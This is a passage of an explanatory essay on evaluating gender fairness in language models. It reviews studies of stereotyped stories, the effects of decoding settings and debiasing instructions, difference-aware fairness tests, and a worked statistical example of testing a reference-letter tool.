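Two of the probes use the same stereotyped statements, such as "I am emotional", so their short and long answers can be compared more closely. In one, the model chooses whether men or women are more likely to say this. In the other, it writes a character whose motto is the statement. Across the 12 models, the two probes' published stereotype scores have a correlation of −0.61. The models that chose the stereotyped answer more often were, if anything, less likely to write a stereotyped character. Twelve related models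 aren't enough to establish a negative link, but there is no sign that the short question could replace the writing task.

Such correlations can depend heavily on a few models. The correlation between BBQ and the characters with occupations falls from 0.64 to −0.18 when the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are excluded. BBQ may separate weak models from strong ones without helping anyone choose among the strong ones.

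Pikuliak found the twelve models strikingly similar. This complicates the research on correlations, because a correlation across models depends on the differences between them. If every model mostly writes nurses as women, a short test may correctly predict that the next model will too, and still be useless for ranking the models. A short test may therefore be more useful for finding out whether stereotyping is likely at all than for choosing a model.

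### Bedtime stories and talking animals

Work from 2026 also shows both shared habits and sharp differences between tasks. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. The requests varied the storyteller and the family's country of origin, but were otherwise identical except for whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (taking action and achieving things) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and connection with others). The balance shifted in this direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though in one the shift was too small to be sure of.

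The difference is small. A 150-word story for a son has about 0.4 more words about agency and half a word less about communion than one for a daughter. A parent wouldn't notice this in one story, although it might matter over a childhood of them. Even within this one task, word counts are an imperfect guide to what readers notice. When three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements had a correlation of 0.67 with the counts for communion but only 0.25 for agency.

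Stories about animals reverse one of GenderBench's main findings. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal, such as a bear or a cat, says it must go somewhere. Across 23,800 stories, the animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. In the rest, the models used "it", "they" or no pronoun. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so an evaluator who had seen only GenderBench's character profiles would probably have expected it to write too many female animals.

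Lum and colleagues' method would leave out the 57% of animal stories without "he" or "she". In the rest, the skew is (40.6 − 2.2) / 42.8, or 0.90, close to the maximum. In an earlier survey with nearly the same opening, people made the animal male in 39.9% of stories and female in 13.4%, a skew of 0.50. The models used male pronouns about as often as people did, and female pronouns about a sixth as often. The skew doesn't show how often the models avoided gender, which may or may not be a good way to handle such a story.

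The role that a system gives a model can also affect its bias. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar (2026) analysed 23,400 stories about Indian professionals and found more stereotyping when the assigned personality had traits such as narcissism, though the pattern varied between models and languages. A company could therefore find a model's stories acceptable in testing, then get different results after giving its chatbot a personality.

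### A single score or a profile

A buyer comparing models by their GenderBench averages would miss large differences between them. The averages for the twelve models run only from 0.13 to 0.17, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.13 and Llama 3.1 8B at 0.14. But on the test of who is more likely to make a stereotyped remark, Gemini scores 0.69 and Llama 0.11. On the test of writing characters with occupations, Gemini scores 0.57 and Llama 0.84.

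In GenderBench's published scores, no model matches or beats another on every measure. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, but any overall ranking still depends on how much weight each measure gets. An equal average counts a quarrel over laundry as heavily as a hiring decision, whereas an employer would want hiring to count for more.

Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, average seven measures into a single score for each of 22 models. The measures include whether a model keeps to a person's pronouns, how its tone changes with the pronoun, and whether it solves maths problems equally well whichever pronoun is used. They also publish the separate scores, which show that Claude 4 did well on pronouns and tone but poorly on stereotypes.

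The index also has a demanding standard of fairness built into it. For occupations, it compares the pronouns a model writes with an equal split among ten sets of pronouns. Eight of the ten are rare, such as "ze" and "thon", and "they" is left out. A model that wrote "he" half the time and "she" half the time would score 1 − (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.1²), or 0.60 out of 1. Somebody who thinks an even split between women and men is fair would disagree with that score, and could not find the reason for it in the overall index.

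A profile shows such disagreements, but it still needs interpreting. GenderBench's scores record what twelve models did at one temperature, mostly with one wording for each task. They also support predictions about the models themselves, such as "asked for a character with a given job, this model will usually pick the stereotyped gender". In terms of dispositions, each row of the profile describes one tendency under one set of conditions.

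A profile doesn't justify a prediction about a use that nobody has tested. Pikuliak compares gender bias to a "jagged frontier", a phrase other researchers coined for the way AI does well at one task and fails at another that looks no harder. On that view, adding more probes makes the profile more useful but never complete, so a publisher who wants animal stories would still have to test the model on them.

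## Does a gender result hold when the settings or the task change?

A publisher that tests a model on animal stories learns how it behaves with one system prompt, one wording of the request and one temperature. Researchers can find out how much the result depends on these and other settings by varying them while keeping the weights fixed. Changing the task raises a further problem, because fair treatment of women and men may mean something different in the new task.

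### One set of weights at 24 settings

Recent evidence on settings comes from diffusion language models, which generate text differently from the models described so far. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, the network uses the words filled in so far to calculate probabilities for every remaining blank, and the software fills in some of them. It may therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning, whereas an ordinary language model produces one token after another from left to right.

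Filling several blanks at once saves time, but the software then chooses each word independently of the others. In "The nurse put on ___ coat because ___ was cold", it could fill the first blank with "his" and the second with "she".

Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested three diffusion models, LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, and varied three settings:

- how many blanks the software fills per step (1, 2, 4 or 8 on average)
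- how long a block of text it completes before moving on to the next (8, 32 or 128 tokens)
- which blanks it fills first (those the model is most certain about, or a different order, which is random for the two LLaDA models)

This makes 24 combinations. At each one, the models answered 10,000 questions from a version of BBQ in which they write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Half the questions lack the information needed to answer them. For these, the bias score is

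(stereotyped answers − answers that go against the stereotype) / all answers.

If 100 of a model's answers include 20 that follow the stereotype, 8 that go against it and 72 that correctly say nobody can tell, the model scores 0.12.

LLaDA-8B's score ranged from 0.095 to 0.153, and LLaDA-1.5's from 0.111 to 0.157. Dream-7B gave few usable answers at its fastest settings. At the nine settings where at least 85% of its answers were usable, its score ranged from 0.086 to 0.198. When a question did contain the answer, the LLaDA models' scores stayed close to zero at every setting.

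Changing only the order in which the model fills the blanks could reverse a comparison. The table shows the scores for blocks of 32 tokens when the model fills one blank per step.

| Model | Most certain blanks first | Other order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| Dream-7B | 0.095 | 0.183 |

Dream was the least biased of the three models under the first order and the most biased under the second, so an evaluator who tested only one order would miss the reversal. Across all 24 settings, LLaDA-8B had the lowest score 16 times, Dream six times and LLaDA-1.5 twice. Two of Dream's six first-place results are meaningless because more than 99% of its answers in those settings were unusable. Those two settings are also effectively the same, since a block of eight blanks filled in a single step has no order to vary.

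Some other changes in rank are also too small to matter. With about 5,000 questions, a score near 0.12 has a margin of error of at least 0.015, and the two LLaDA models often differed by less than that. Dream's rise from 0.095 to 0.183 is much too large to be due to chance, although about 14% of its answers in the second order were unusable, compared with 2% in the first.

The study gives little evidence about gender in particular. At its default settings, LLaDA-8B scored 0.04 on questions about gender identity and 0.47 on questions about age. Saito and colleagues combined all eleven subjects when they compared settings, so the changes in score may come mostly from age, appearance and social class, where the models were most biased. The study shows that a verdict on bias can depend on settings unrelated to any social group, but not how often that happens with gender.

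### Sampling and instructions in older models

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) provide direct evidence about gender from ordinary language models in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*. They had two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, complete openings such as "The man worked as" 100 times at each setting, varying the temperature, top-k and top-p. Top-k limits the choice to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A classifier then judged whether each text presented the person's group negatively.

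As the temperature increased, the share of GPT-2's texts that presented women negatively rose from 15.6% to 28.1%, and the share for men rose from 26.6% to 32.9%. The gap between women and men fell from 11 percentage points to about 5, so GPT-2 became fairer by a standard that compares groups. But it also wrote more negative text about both groups, with the larger increase for women. The high temperature is therefore better for someone who cares only about equal rates, but worse for someone who cares about how often the model presents women negatively.

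For other groups, a setting could even change which one had less negative texts. In one comparison with GPT-2, that group switched from Christians to Muslims when p passed about 0.65. Dhamala and colleagues also found that settings that produced more varied text produced more negative text, with correlations above 0.83. A developer who adjusts the settings to make stories less repetitive may therefore change a fairness result without meaning to.

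Instructions can have an equally large effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 descriptions of people and asked for a yes or no on 70 kinds of decision, such as approving a mortgage or making a job offer. A "yes" always favored the person. They varied only the person's age, race and gender, which produced 9,450 questions.

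"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" converted the probability of a yes, p, into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. If the white man has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1 means the other group's chance is 73%. Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men. The preference was smaller when the description gave a name instead of stating the person's gender.

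Tamkin and colleagues then rewrote the questions in six other styles. Emotional language made the differences larger and a formal bulleted list made them smaller, but the same groups were generally ahead. Adding an instruction had a clearer effect. When they told Claude that the law forbade considering protected characteristics, or told it to imagine a profile without them, the average score over seven characteristics fell to about 0.15, the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance. The new decisions still correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so Claude hadn't just begun to give everyone the same answer.

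A lender that added such an instruction and a lender that didn't would get noticeably different results from the same weights. Rewriting the questions changed the size of the preference but not its direction, so it is less of a problem for anyone who wants to judge the model itself.

Some results hardly change with the settings. In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024), researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the winners of Nobel Prizes, and 93.3% of GPT-4's names were male at temperature 0 and 93.4% at temperature 1. This is probably because the question has a right answer, and a model that has learned it gives the winner's name a probability close to 1. Temperature can change the result much more when many different words would do, as in a story.

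### Does the response to settings belong to the model?

Someone who thinks we can judge a model itself could compare its bias to a liquid's boiling point. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, but the way its boiling point changes with pressure is still a property of water, and it differs for other liquids. Similarly, for any given prompt and settings, a model's weights determine how probable each output is. A table of bias scores at every setting would therefore describe the model, even though no single score does.

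The diffusion results support this reply. The change of order nearly doubled Dream's score but moved LLaDA-8B's by only 0.004. The software made a similar change for both models, so the difference in effect must come largely from the models.

Training can also lower a model's bias scores at every setting. Saito and colleagues trained a version of LLaDA-8B to match the predictions it makes later, when fewer blanks remain. For questions without enough information, they added a penalty for giving unequal probabilities to words for contrasting groups, such as "man" and "woman". This version scored between 0.007 and 0.040 across the 24 settings, well below the original model's best score of 0.095. An evaluator can therefore say that the new version is less biased on this test without naming a setting. However, the training also reduced the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 75% to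 71%.

Other comparisons depend more on the settings. A simpler method, which trained LLaDA-8B only on the correct answers, reduced its score from about 0.12 to 0.015 at the default settings. At a faster setting, with blocks of 128 tokens and eight blanks filled per step, the score was 0.086. A company that ran the model fast to save money would lose most of the improvement the developer measured. When one model is better at slow settings and another at fast ones, an evaluator has to decide which settings matter before ranking the models.

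So the reply is right that there are facts about how a model responds to settings, and these facts can sometimes justify a general comparison. But Barocas and colleagues could accept this, because the curve shows measured bias and their claim is about fairness. To judge fairness from the curve, someone has to decide what a fair result would be, and the right answer may change even when the settings don't.

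### When fair treatment means different treatment

The 70 decisions that Tamkin and colleagues tested include approving a mortgage and going on a date. A lender should give equally qualified women and men the same chance of a mortgage, so a score of zero is a sensible aim for that decision. It is a strange aim for dating, where most people take gender into account and few would call that unfair.

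In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use the dating example to argue that researchers have too often treated fairness as ignoring differences between groups. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike. Their own tests measure whether a model can distinguish between groups when it should, and only then.

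Stanford HAI's *AI’s Fairness Problem* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, contrasts two kinds of CV entry. Whether an applicant played women's or men's tennis should make no difference to an employer. But membership of a "Women in STEM" group has different connotations from membership of a "Men in STEM" group, because women have had to struggle for a place in science and engineering. Software that ignored every mention of gender would handle the tennis entries correctly but miss the difference between the STEM groups.

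Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law allows different treatment. The other four are about values, such as which of two remarks would do more harm. In each set, the correct answer to half the questions is one of two groups, and to the other half it is that there is no relevant difference.

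They calculate two scores. The figures below are invented, and the first group is the correct answer whenever there is a difference.

| | Model names first group | Model names second group | Model says no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| Groups don't differ | 120 | 80 | 800 |

**Difference awareness** is the share of the first 1,000 questions that the model gets right, which is 600/1,000, or 0.60. **Contextual awareness** measures whether the model makes distinctions only when it should. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of that number and the distinctions made where there is no difference, which is 600 / (600 + 120 + 80), or 0.75. Random guessing would score about a third on both.

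Neither score is enough alone. A model that named a group in answer to every question, and always chose the right one where there was a difference, would score a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. The 100 answers in the first row that name the wrong group lower the difference awareness score but don't directly lower contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues ran ten models from 2024 on these questions. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1 on existing fairness tests, including BBQ and the decisions that Tamkin and colleagues devised, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Models with better general knowledge tended to have more contextual awareness, but they were no better at recognising differences. These models are now several generations old, so the results are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging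 current chatbots.

The most important result for the question of tasks is that debiasing instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Wang and colleagues added four instructions that other researchers had proposed, one at a time, to the system prompts of three of the larger models. One, about ignoring protected characteristics, was a version of the instruction that had worked so well for Tamkin and colleagues. Difference awareness fell most on questions about values, but some correct answers about facts also became wrong. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then answer that neither women nor men were once the instruction was added.

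An instruction that makes lending decisions fairer can therefore make answers about the workforce false. The opposite instruction didn't solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues told models to pay attention to differences and unequal power, difference awareness rose on questions about values, but contextual awareness generally fell. The models became more likely to distinguish between groups, including where they shouldn't.

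### Push-ups and the army's rules

In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked Claude whether the army could require John to do more push-ups than Mary, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. Claude replied that the American military's basic fitness tests were now gender-neutral. That was false at the time, because the requirements differed by sex.

Stating the same requirement for Mary and John helps neither of them, because a woman or a man who relied on that answer could prepare for the wrong test. The fair answer is the accurate one, which states a different requirement for each. If the army later changed its rules, a different answer would become correct, although nothing about fairness had changed.

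Whether the army should set different fitness requirements for men and women is a separate question from whether a chatbot reports them correctly. One person might defend the requirements because a fitness test should measure how fit someone is for their body, while another might say that soldiers doing the same job should meet the same standard. A chatbot can report the rule correctly without taking either side, and an evaluator who marks the report as biased because it mentions sex has confused the two questions.

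The exchange is only an anecdote, and the larger results don't isolate gender either. Wang and colleagues combine questions about women and men with questions about race and religion. Many people would also dispute the answers they count as correct on questions about values. One set assumes that employers should try harder to recruit groups underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so someone who opposes such efforts would mark the answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to pick the sets whose values they share instead of averaging all eight.

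### Facts, guesses and stories

People also use the same statistic both to describe groups and to judge individuals. Even if women in the United States live longer than men on average, a doctor can't use that average to determine which of two patients will live longer. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this distinction, using 19 American statistics on subjects such as income, education, crime and health.

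In their factual questions, Huang and colleagues ask the model which group has the highest or lowest figure, and they score it by the share of correct answers. In their other questions, they present people who differ in name, age, gender and race, and ask the model to guess something about them, such as who is most likely to do well enough to get into university. They want the answers to these questions to be spread evenly, because they think nobody should apply a group's average to an individual.

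They prove that one set of answers can't do well on both standards. With two possible answers, such as "women" and "men", suppose a share a of the model's answers match the statistics. The evenness of its answers, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, can then be at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

Evenness can reach 1 if half the answers are correct, but it can't exceed 0.47 if 90% are correct, and it is 0 if all are correct. A model that approached every question the same way would have to give up either accuracy or evenness.

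The six language models in the study mostly avoided this conflict by treating the two kinds of question differently. They answered 84% to 97% of the factual questions about gender correctly and scored above 98% for fairness when they guessed about individuals. This is modest evidence that one model can suit uses with conflicting standards, though it has to apply the right standard to each question, and the questions in this study were simple.

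However, Huang and colleagues also give a perfect fairness score to a model whose answers to "who is most likely" and "who is least likely" have the same distribution. A model that always answered "the man" would therefore get a perfect score. That may be reasonable if the aim is to avoid linking men with any particular trait, but an employer who always picked the man would hardly be fair.

The models also did not fully separate facts from guesses, because a true statement about a group changed their judgements of individuals. When the prompt began by stating which gender had the highest figure on a measure and then asked who was likely to be high on it, the models chose a person of that gender 66% to 70% of the time. An even split would have been 50%.

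A statistician might defend the models here because, if nothing else is known about two people, a guess that follows the group averages will be right more often than a random one. Huang and colleagues' standard makes sense only with the moral premise that people deserve to be judged on their own record and not on their gender. That premise is more attractive for university places than for a doctor deciding whom to screen for a disease that mostly affects women, where ignoring sex could lead to deaths. So even among guesses about individuals, the right standard depends on what the guess is for.

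### The nurse in the story and the nurses in the country

Stories fit neither of Huang and colleagues' categories. Suppose 90% of the nurses in some country are women. A company there uses a language model to write bedtime stories, and a newspaper uses the same model to describe the nursing workforce.

The company can reasonably aim for an even split of female and male nurses across many stories. Children may take ideas about their own future from the stories, which aren't presented as a sample of the country's hospitals. But if the newspaper reported that half the country's nurses were men, it would mislead readers with a false figure and could hide real problems, such as low pay in a mostly female occupation or the difficulty of recruiting men.

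The usual metrics score both tasks the same way. If the model invented 100 nurses to match the workforce, 90 would be women, and their score on the neutrality metric that Lum and colleagues used would be 0.8, close to the worst possible. With 50 women and 50 men, the score would be 0, the best possible. The company could use that metric for its stories, but if the newspaper used it, it would be rewarding its model for getting the facts wrong. The accurate figure also varies by country, much as the right hiring rule changed between towns with different applicants.

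Standards other than an even split between women and men are defensible for stories, too. A novelist writing about a hospital ward in 1950 may want nearly all the nurses to be women, and a parent may ask for a story about a male nurse like the child's father. An even split also leaves out non-binary people. Wang and colleagues consider such requests underspecified because the user doesn't say whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

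One suggestion is to let users decide. Google Translate has done this for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". A story service could similarly ask the parent whether the nurse should be a man or a woman. That works well for one main character, but few parents would want to choose the gender of every bus driver and shopkeeper, so the company still has to pick a standard for those characters.

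It would also have to apply that standard to the service as a whole, since a single story may have only one nurse. If each nurse had an even chance of being a man, a child who heard twenty stories with one nurse each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting only female nurses.

### A standard for every task

Some standards may still hold in every task. The best candidate is that a system shouldn't demean people. This applies to a bedtime story, a loan refusal and an article about nurses, and it doesn't require any particular share of women.

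Turning this standard into a test of outputs is difficult because people can use text that contains demeaning words without demeaning anybody. A company may ask a model for examples of sexist insults to check that its filter catches them. A novelist may need a sexist villain, and a court interpreter has to translate a witness's insult accurately. Corvi and colleagues distinguish between words and what someone does with them. The standard can hold in every task if it forbids the act of demeaning people, but a rule against the words themselves fails in many legitimate tasks.

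Respect can also require attention to gender. Wang and colleagues give the example "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. They argue that the sentence does less harm with "men" in place of "women", because it no longer repeats an established stereotype. Someone could object that an insult to a man is just as wrong as an insult to a woman. People who agree that it is wrong to demean others can still disagree about which sentences do so, or how badly.

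Accuracy is a weaker candidate because, although it is essential in the handover note about Daniel and the answer about push-ups, fiction is full of statements that are false of the real world. A broader rule is to treat women and men alike unless there is a good reason not to. That rule may well hold in every task, but what counts as a good reason depends on the task, as the mortgage and date examples show.

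A universal standard is therefore compatible with much of the claim that fairness depends on the task, because people can share one principle and still need to know the task to tell whether an output violates it. But a universal standard does rule out the stronger idea that each task has its own morality, so that nothing about one use could matter for another. If a model often demeaned women in reply to ordinary requests for stories, letters and medical advice, an employer considering it for writing to applicants would have good reason to worry even before testing it.

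That reasoning works better for condemning a model than for approving one, because a model that never demeaned anyone could still make every nurse in its stories a woman or tell a recruit to prepare for the wrong fitness test.

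## What an evaluation of gender fairness should state, and who should do it

A company that sells a tool for drafting reference letters might advertise that its AI "treats women and men fairly". Nobody could check that claim, because it doesn't specify which features of the letters should be equal, for whom, or how large a difference would prove it false. People who disagree about whether a model can be fair can still agree on what would make such a claim checkable.

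### Seven things to state before testing

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, recommend that evaluators first specify an amount, a concept, the outputs to examine, and a population. For the letter tool, these could be the percentage-point gap (amount) in mentions of leadership (concept) in first drafts (outputs) about office staff in Britain (population).

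Those four blanks don't cover everything that can change a result. Changing the settings can reverse a comparison between models, and the same gap can matter for one decision but not for another. A fuller list has seven items.

| What to state | Example for the letter tool |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafting a reference for a job application from a manager's notes |
| People | The managers who use the tool and the employees the letters describe |
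| Prompts | 500 sets of notes, each used once with a woman's name and pronouns and once with a man's |
| System settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature and filters |
| Harm | Women's letters leave out leadership, which may cost them jobs |
| Standard of comparison | For the same notes, a gap of at most three percentage points |
| Decision | Whether to sell the tool as it is |

The second item has two parts because a letter can be unfair to the manager who requests it or to the employee it describes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls fairness to the user "first-person fairness" and fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges "third-person fairness". In its example, Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. The letter affects Lakisha, Emily and Harvard, and also how people think of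 women as academics. A test that varied only the employee's name would not detect whether the tool wrote clumsier letters when the manager was a woman.

Naming the harm also helps an evaluator reject unsuitable measures. Truong and colleagues examined three common measures of stereotyping. The first uses software to rate how positive a text is and compares the ratings across groups. It can miss patronising praise. A letter that calls Anna "warm and always cheerful" would be rated as positive, but it might help her application less than a drier letter saying that she ran a team of twelve. The second counts the words that set a marginalised group apart from a dominant one, and the third averages emotional ratings that psychologists have given to individual words. The three measures use different scales, and none has a threshold above which a difference counts as unjustified.

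Truong and colleagues want evaluators to set such a limit for each use. They suggest that a general assistant that produced offensive text 1% of the time might be acceptable, while a mental health service with the same rate might not be. They also accept that nobody can test for everything, so they advise choosing what to test first by looking at how common and how severe a harm is, and how it falls on different groups. By that advice, the letter company should check for missing achievements before checking whether women's letters have longer paragraphs.

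### Which differences are justified

Equal treatment isn't always the right standard, as the army's push-up rules showed, so an evaluator has to say which differences between people may affect the result. Truong and colleagues use a principle called fair equality of chances, which comes from work in political philosophy. It divides the facts about a person into morally decisive factors, which can justify a difference, and morally arbitrary ones, which can't. With b for the benefit or harm, d for the decisive factors, and s and s′ for any two values of the arbitrary factors, a system satisfies the principle if

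F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d) for every d.

F is the distribution of the benefit. In the letter tool, b could be whether a letter mentions leadership, s the employee's gender, and d what the notes say about leading other people. Women and men with equivalent notes should then be equally likely to get a letter that mentions leadership.

The choice of d can change the verdict. For example, 40% of the notes managers write about women might say that the person led a team, compared with 60% of the notes about men. Suppose the tool mentions leadership in 80% of letters based on notes that mention it and in 20% of the other letters, whatever the person's gender. Leadership then appears in 44% of women's letters and 56% of men's. The tool satisfies the principle despite this 12-point gap, because the whole gap comes from the notes.

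That defence depends on the quality of the notes, and managers may have overlooked women who led projects without a formal title. Truong and colleagues discuss the same problem with giving paid subscribers better service, which seems fair but disadvantages people who can't afford to subscribe. They say that developers can try to weaken the link between the decisive factor and the arbitrary one, or decide how much the decisive factor may count. The letter company could weaken the link by having the tool ask every manager whether the employee had led anybody.

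An evaluator can't tell from the principle which factors are decisive. Two people could apply it correctly and still disagree about the tool because one accepts the notes as a justification and the other doesn't, but they would at least know why they disagreed.

### What someone could do with the result

A test that measures the right thing may still not help people decide what to do. Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, call a bias measure "actionable" to the degree that its results let people make informed decisions. They ask those who propose a measure to explain what they mean by bias, why people need the measure, what scores are possible and which is ideal, where it applies, and how reliable it is.

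They checked 146 papers that proposed bias measures. In a quarter of the papers, they couldn't tell what kind of bias the measure was for. Almost half didn't mention any intended use. About three-quarters gave an ideal score, but only a third of those discussed why it was ideal or how to interpret it. One paper opened with the danger of software marking down women's CVs, then measured how stereotypically text represented different groups, so an employer couldn't use its score to decide whether to keep a CV filter.

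Amazon's findings about its hiring tool are a better example of results that people could act on. The company began developing software to screen CVs in 2014 and found that it ranked women below men. Among other things, it penalised the word "women's". Because Amazon knew which terms were causing the problem, it was able to edit the software to treat them neutrally. It later disbanded the team and kept a much weaker version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. But Delobelle and colleagues point out that Amazon didn't publish its results while it was using the system. Applicants therefore had no reason to withdraw, and regulators had no results to act on.

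So the seventh item on the list, the decision, depends on who will read the result. The letter company can rewrite its system prompt. An employer can stop using the tool or tell managers to check each draft. The employee can do very little, since people often don't see their own references.

### Five hundred letters for women and five hundred for men

In the invented test, 210 of the 500 letters for women mention leadership, and 265 of the 500 for men. The rates are 42% and 53%, a gap of 11 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

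√(0.42 × 0.58 / 500 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 500) ≈ 0.031.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 5 to 17 points. This calculation treats all 1,000 letters as independent, but each woman's letter is based on the same notes as a man's. Accounting for these pairs would probably narrow the interval somewhat.

The whole interval lies above the company's limit of three points, so the tool fails. With a limit of 10 points the test would have been inconclusive, and with a limit of 20 the tool would have passed. The company therefore has to choose the limit before it sees the letters. With only 50 letters for each gender and the same rates, the margin of error would have been about 19 points instead of 6, and the company couldn't have ruled out a gap of zero.

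Within each pair, only the name and pronouns differ, so the company can conclude that, with these notes and settings, its tool mentions leadership less often because the employee is a woman. It can't yet tell which letters are wrong. The women's letters may leave out real achievements, or the men's letters may include made-up ones. Finding out requires comparing the letters with the notes. Suppose half the sets of notes say that the person led others.

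| What the notes say | Women's letters that mention leadership | Men's letters that mention leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Led others (250 sets) | 200 (80%) | 240 (96%) |
| Nothing about leading (250 sets) | 10 (4%) | 25 (10%) |
| All (500 sets) | 210 (42%) | 265 (53%) |

Women lose 40 mentions of leadership that men with the same notes get, and men get 15 more undeserved mentions than women do. Raising the women's rate to 53% by adding praise at random would close the gap but make the letters less accurate. A better instruction would be to mention leadership whenever the notes do and never otherwise.

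The American "four-fifths rule", a guideline for spotting discrimination in employment, doesn't apply to this result, even though the women's rate is 79% of the men's, just below the rule's 80% threshold. The rule compares the rates at which employers select people, and nobody in this test has applied for a job. The test also doesn't show that the letters would keep any woman from getting a job. To learn that, the company would have to show the letters to people who hire and see whom they choose to interview.

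How far the result generalizes also depends on the variety of the notes. If the company had used ten sets of notes 50 times each, the gap of 55 letters could have come entirely from two sets, both about sales managers. The interval would look just as precise, but it would be weak evidence about references for nurses or accountants.

None of this supports a conclusion about the same model's bedtime stories. A story about a brave girl has no notes to compare it with and no employee it could treat unfairly, and the story service has its own system prompt and temperature. Girls could lead in the stories as often as boys, or more often. Results on the three longer tasks that Lum and colleagues tested barely predicted one another, so there is little basis for guessing. The letters do give a publisher a reason to test its stories for a similar problem. But if the letter company fixed its prompt,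 the publisher couldn't assume that its stories had changed too.

### Testing on real chats

The letter company can collect managers' notes, but the maker of a general chatbot has to handle every kind of request. Most outside researchers invent prompts and hope they resemble real ones. Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, could use 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users.

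The researchers had the model answer the first message of a conversation again as if the user had a different name, such as Ashley or Brian. Another language model then read pairs of responses and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers told it which response was for whom, and it found harm in almost any difference, even when they swapped the labels. They reduced this problem by hiding the labels and having it work out which response would go to which gender. Its ratings for gender then agreed closely with people's.

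Chance can also produce pairs that look stereotyped. If a woman's letter and a man's letter are drawn at random from the 1,000 drafts, only the man's mentions leadership in 31% of pairs (0.53 × 0.58), and only the woman's does in 20% (0.42 × 0.47). Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second kind of figure from the first, which here gives 11 points, the same as the gap in rates. If names made no difference, the two figures would be equal, however varied the responses.

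For random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model the researchers tested, but it varied widely between tasks. They sorted about a third of the prompts into 66 tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% for story writing, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant gender difference in response quality, such as accuracy or clarity. On four tasks, further training after the first stage had made the bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

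These are some of the best figures on fairness to users, because the prompts are real and the researchers report results by task. But they support a narrower claim than "ChatGPT is fair to women." ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time. Women and men may also ask different questions or write in different styles, and a test that gives the same message two names can't detect unfairness that arises from those differences. The researchers also didn't measure how the responses affected anyone.

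Eloundou and colleagues found some differences that aren't obviously harmful. For example, the models tended to give a story's main character the same gender as the user. A mother might like that in a bedtime story, while a novelist might find it irritating. They report such differences separately from harmful stereotypes, which lets readers apply their own standard.

OpenAI has since replaced the real chats with a fixed set of prompts in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model had given especially biased responses to them. The user gives a name, then asks for something such as a fairytale. Because the prompts are meant to be ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, OpenAI divides the result by ten. The published scores are 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112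 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also has a section on the test.

A fixed set makes it easier to compare versions, and by OpenAI's account GPT-5.5 is not clearly better or worse than the earlier three. But the overall score is harder to act on than the 2024 results because it doesn't separate fairytales from job advice. The division by ten is another problem. A score of 0.0112 is a rate of about 1.1%, more than ten times the highest overall rate that OpenAI reported in 2024. The prompts and the way the model learns the name have both changed, so this doesn't mean bias has increased tenfold. But because of the gap, nobody should treat the published score as the rate in everyday use without checking it against real chats again.

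### If a model can't be unfair, who is to blame?

Even if only actions, outputs and decisions can be unfair, and a model cannot, its developer can still be to blame when other people use it unfairly. In the same way, a landlord can be negligent for letting a flat with a leaking boiler, even though the boiler itself is not to blame. Whether the landlord is negligent depends on what they knew, what a repair would have cost, and whether the tenant had any warning.

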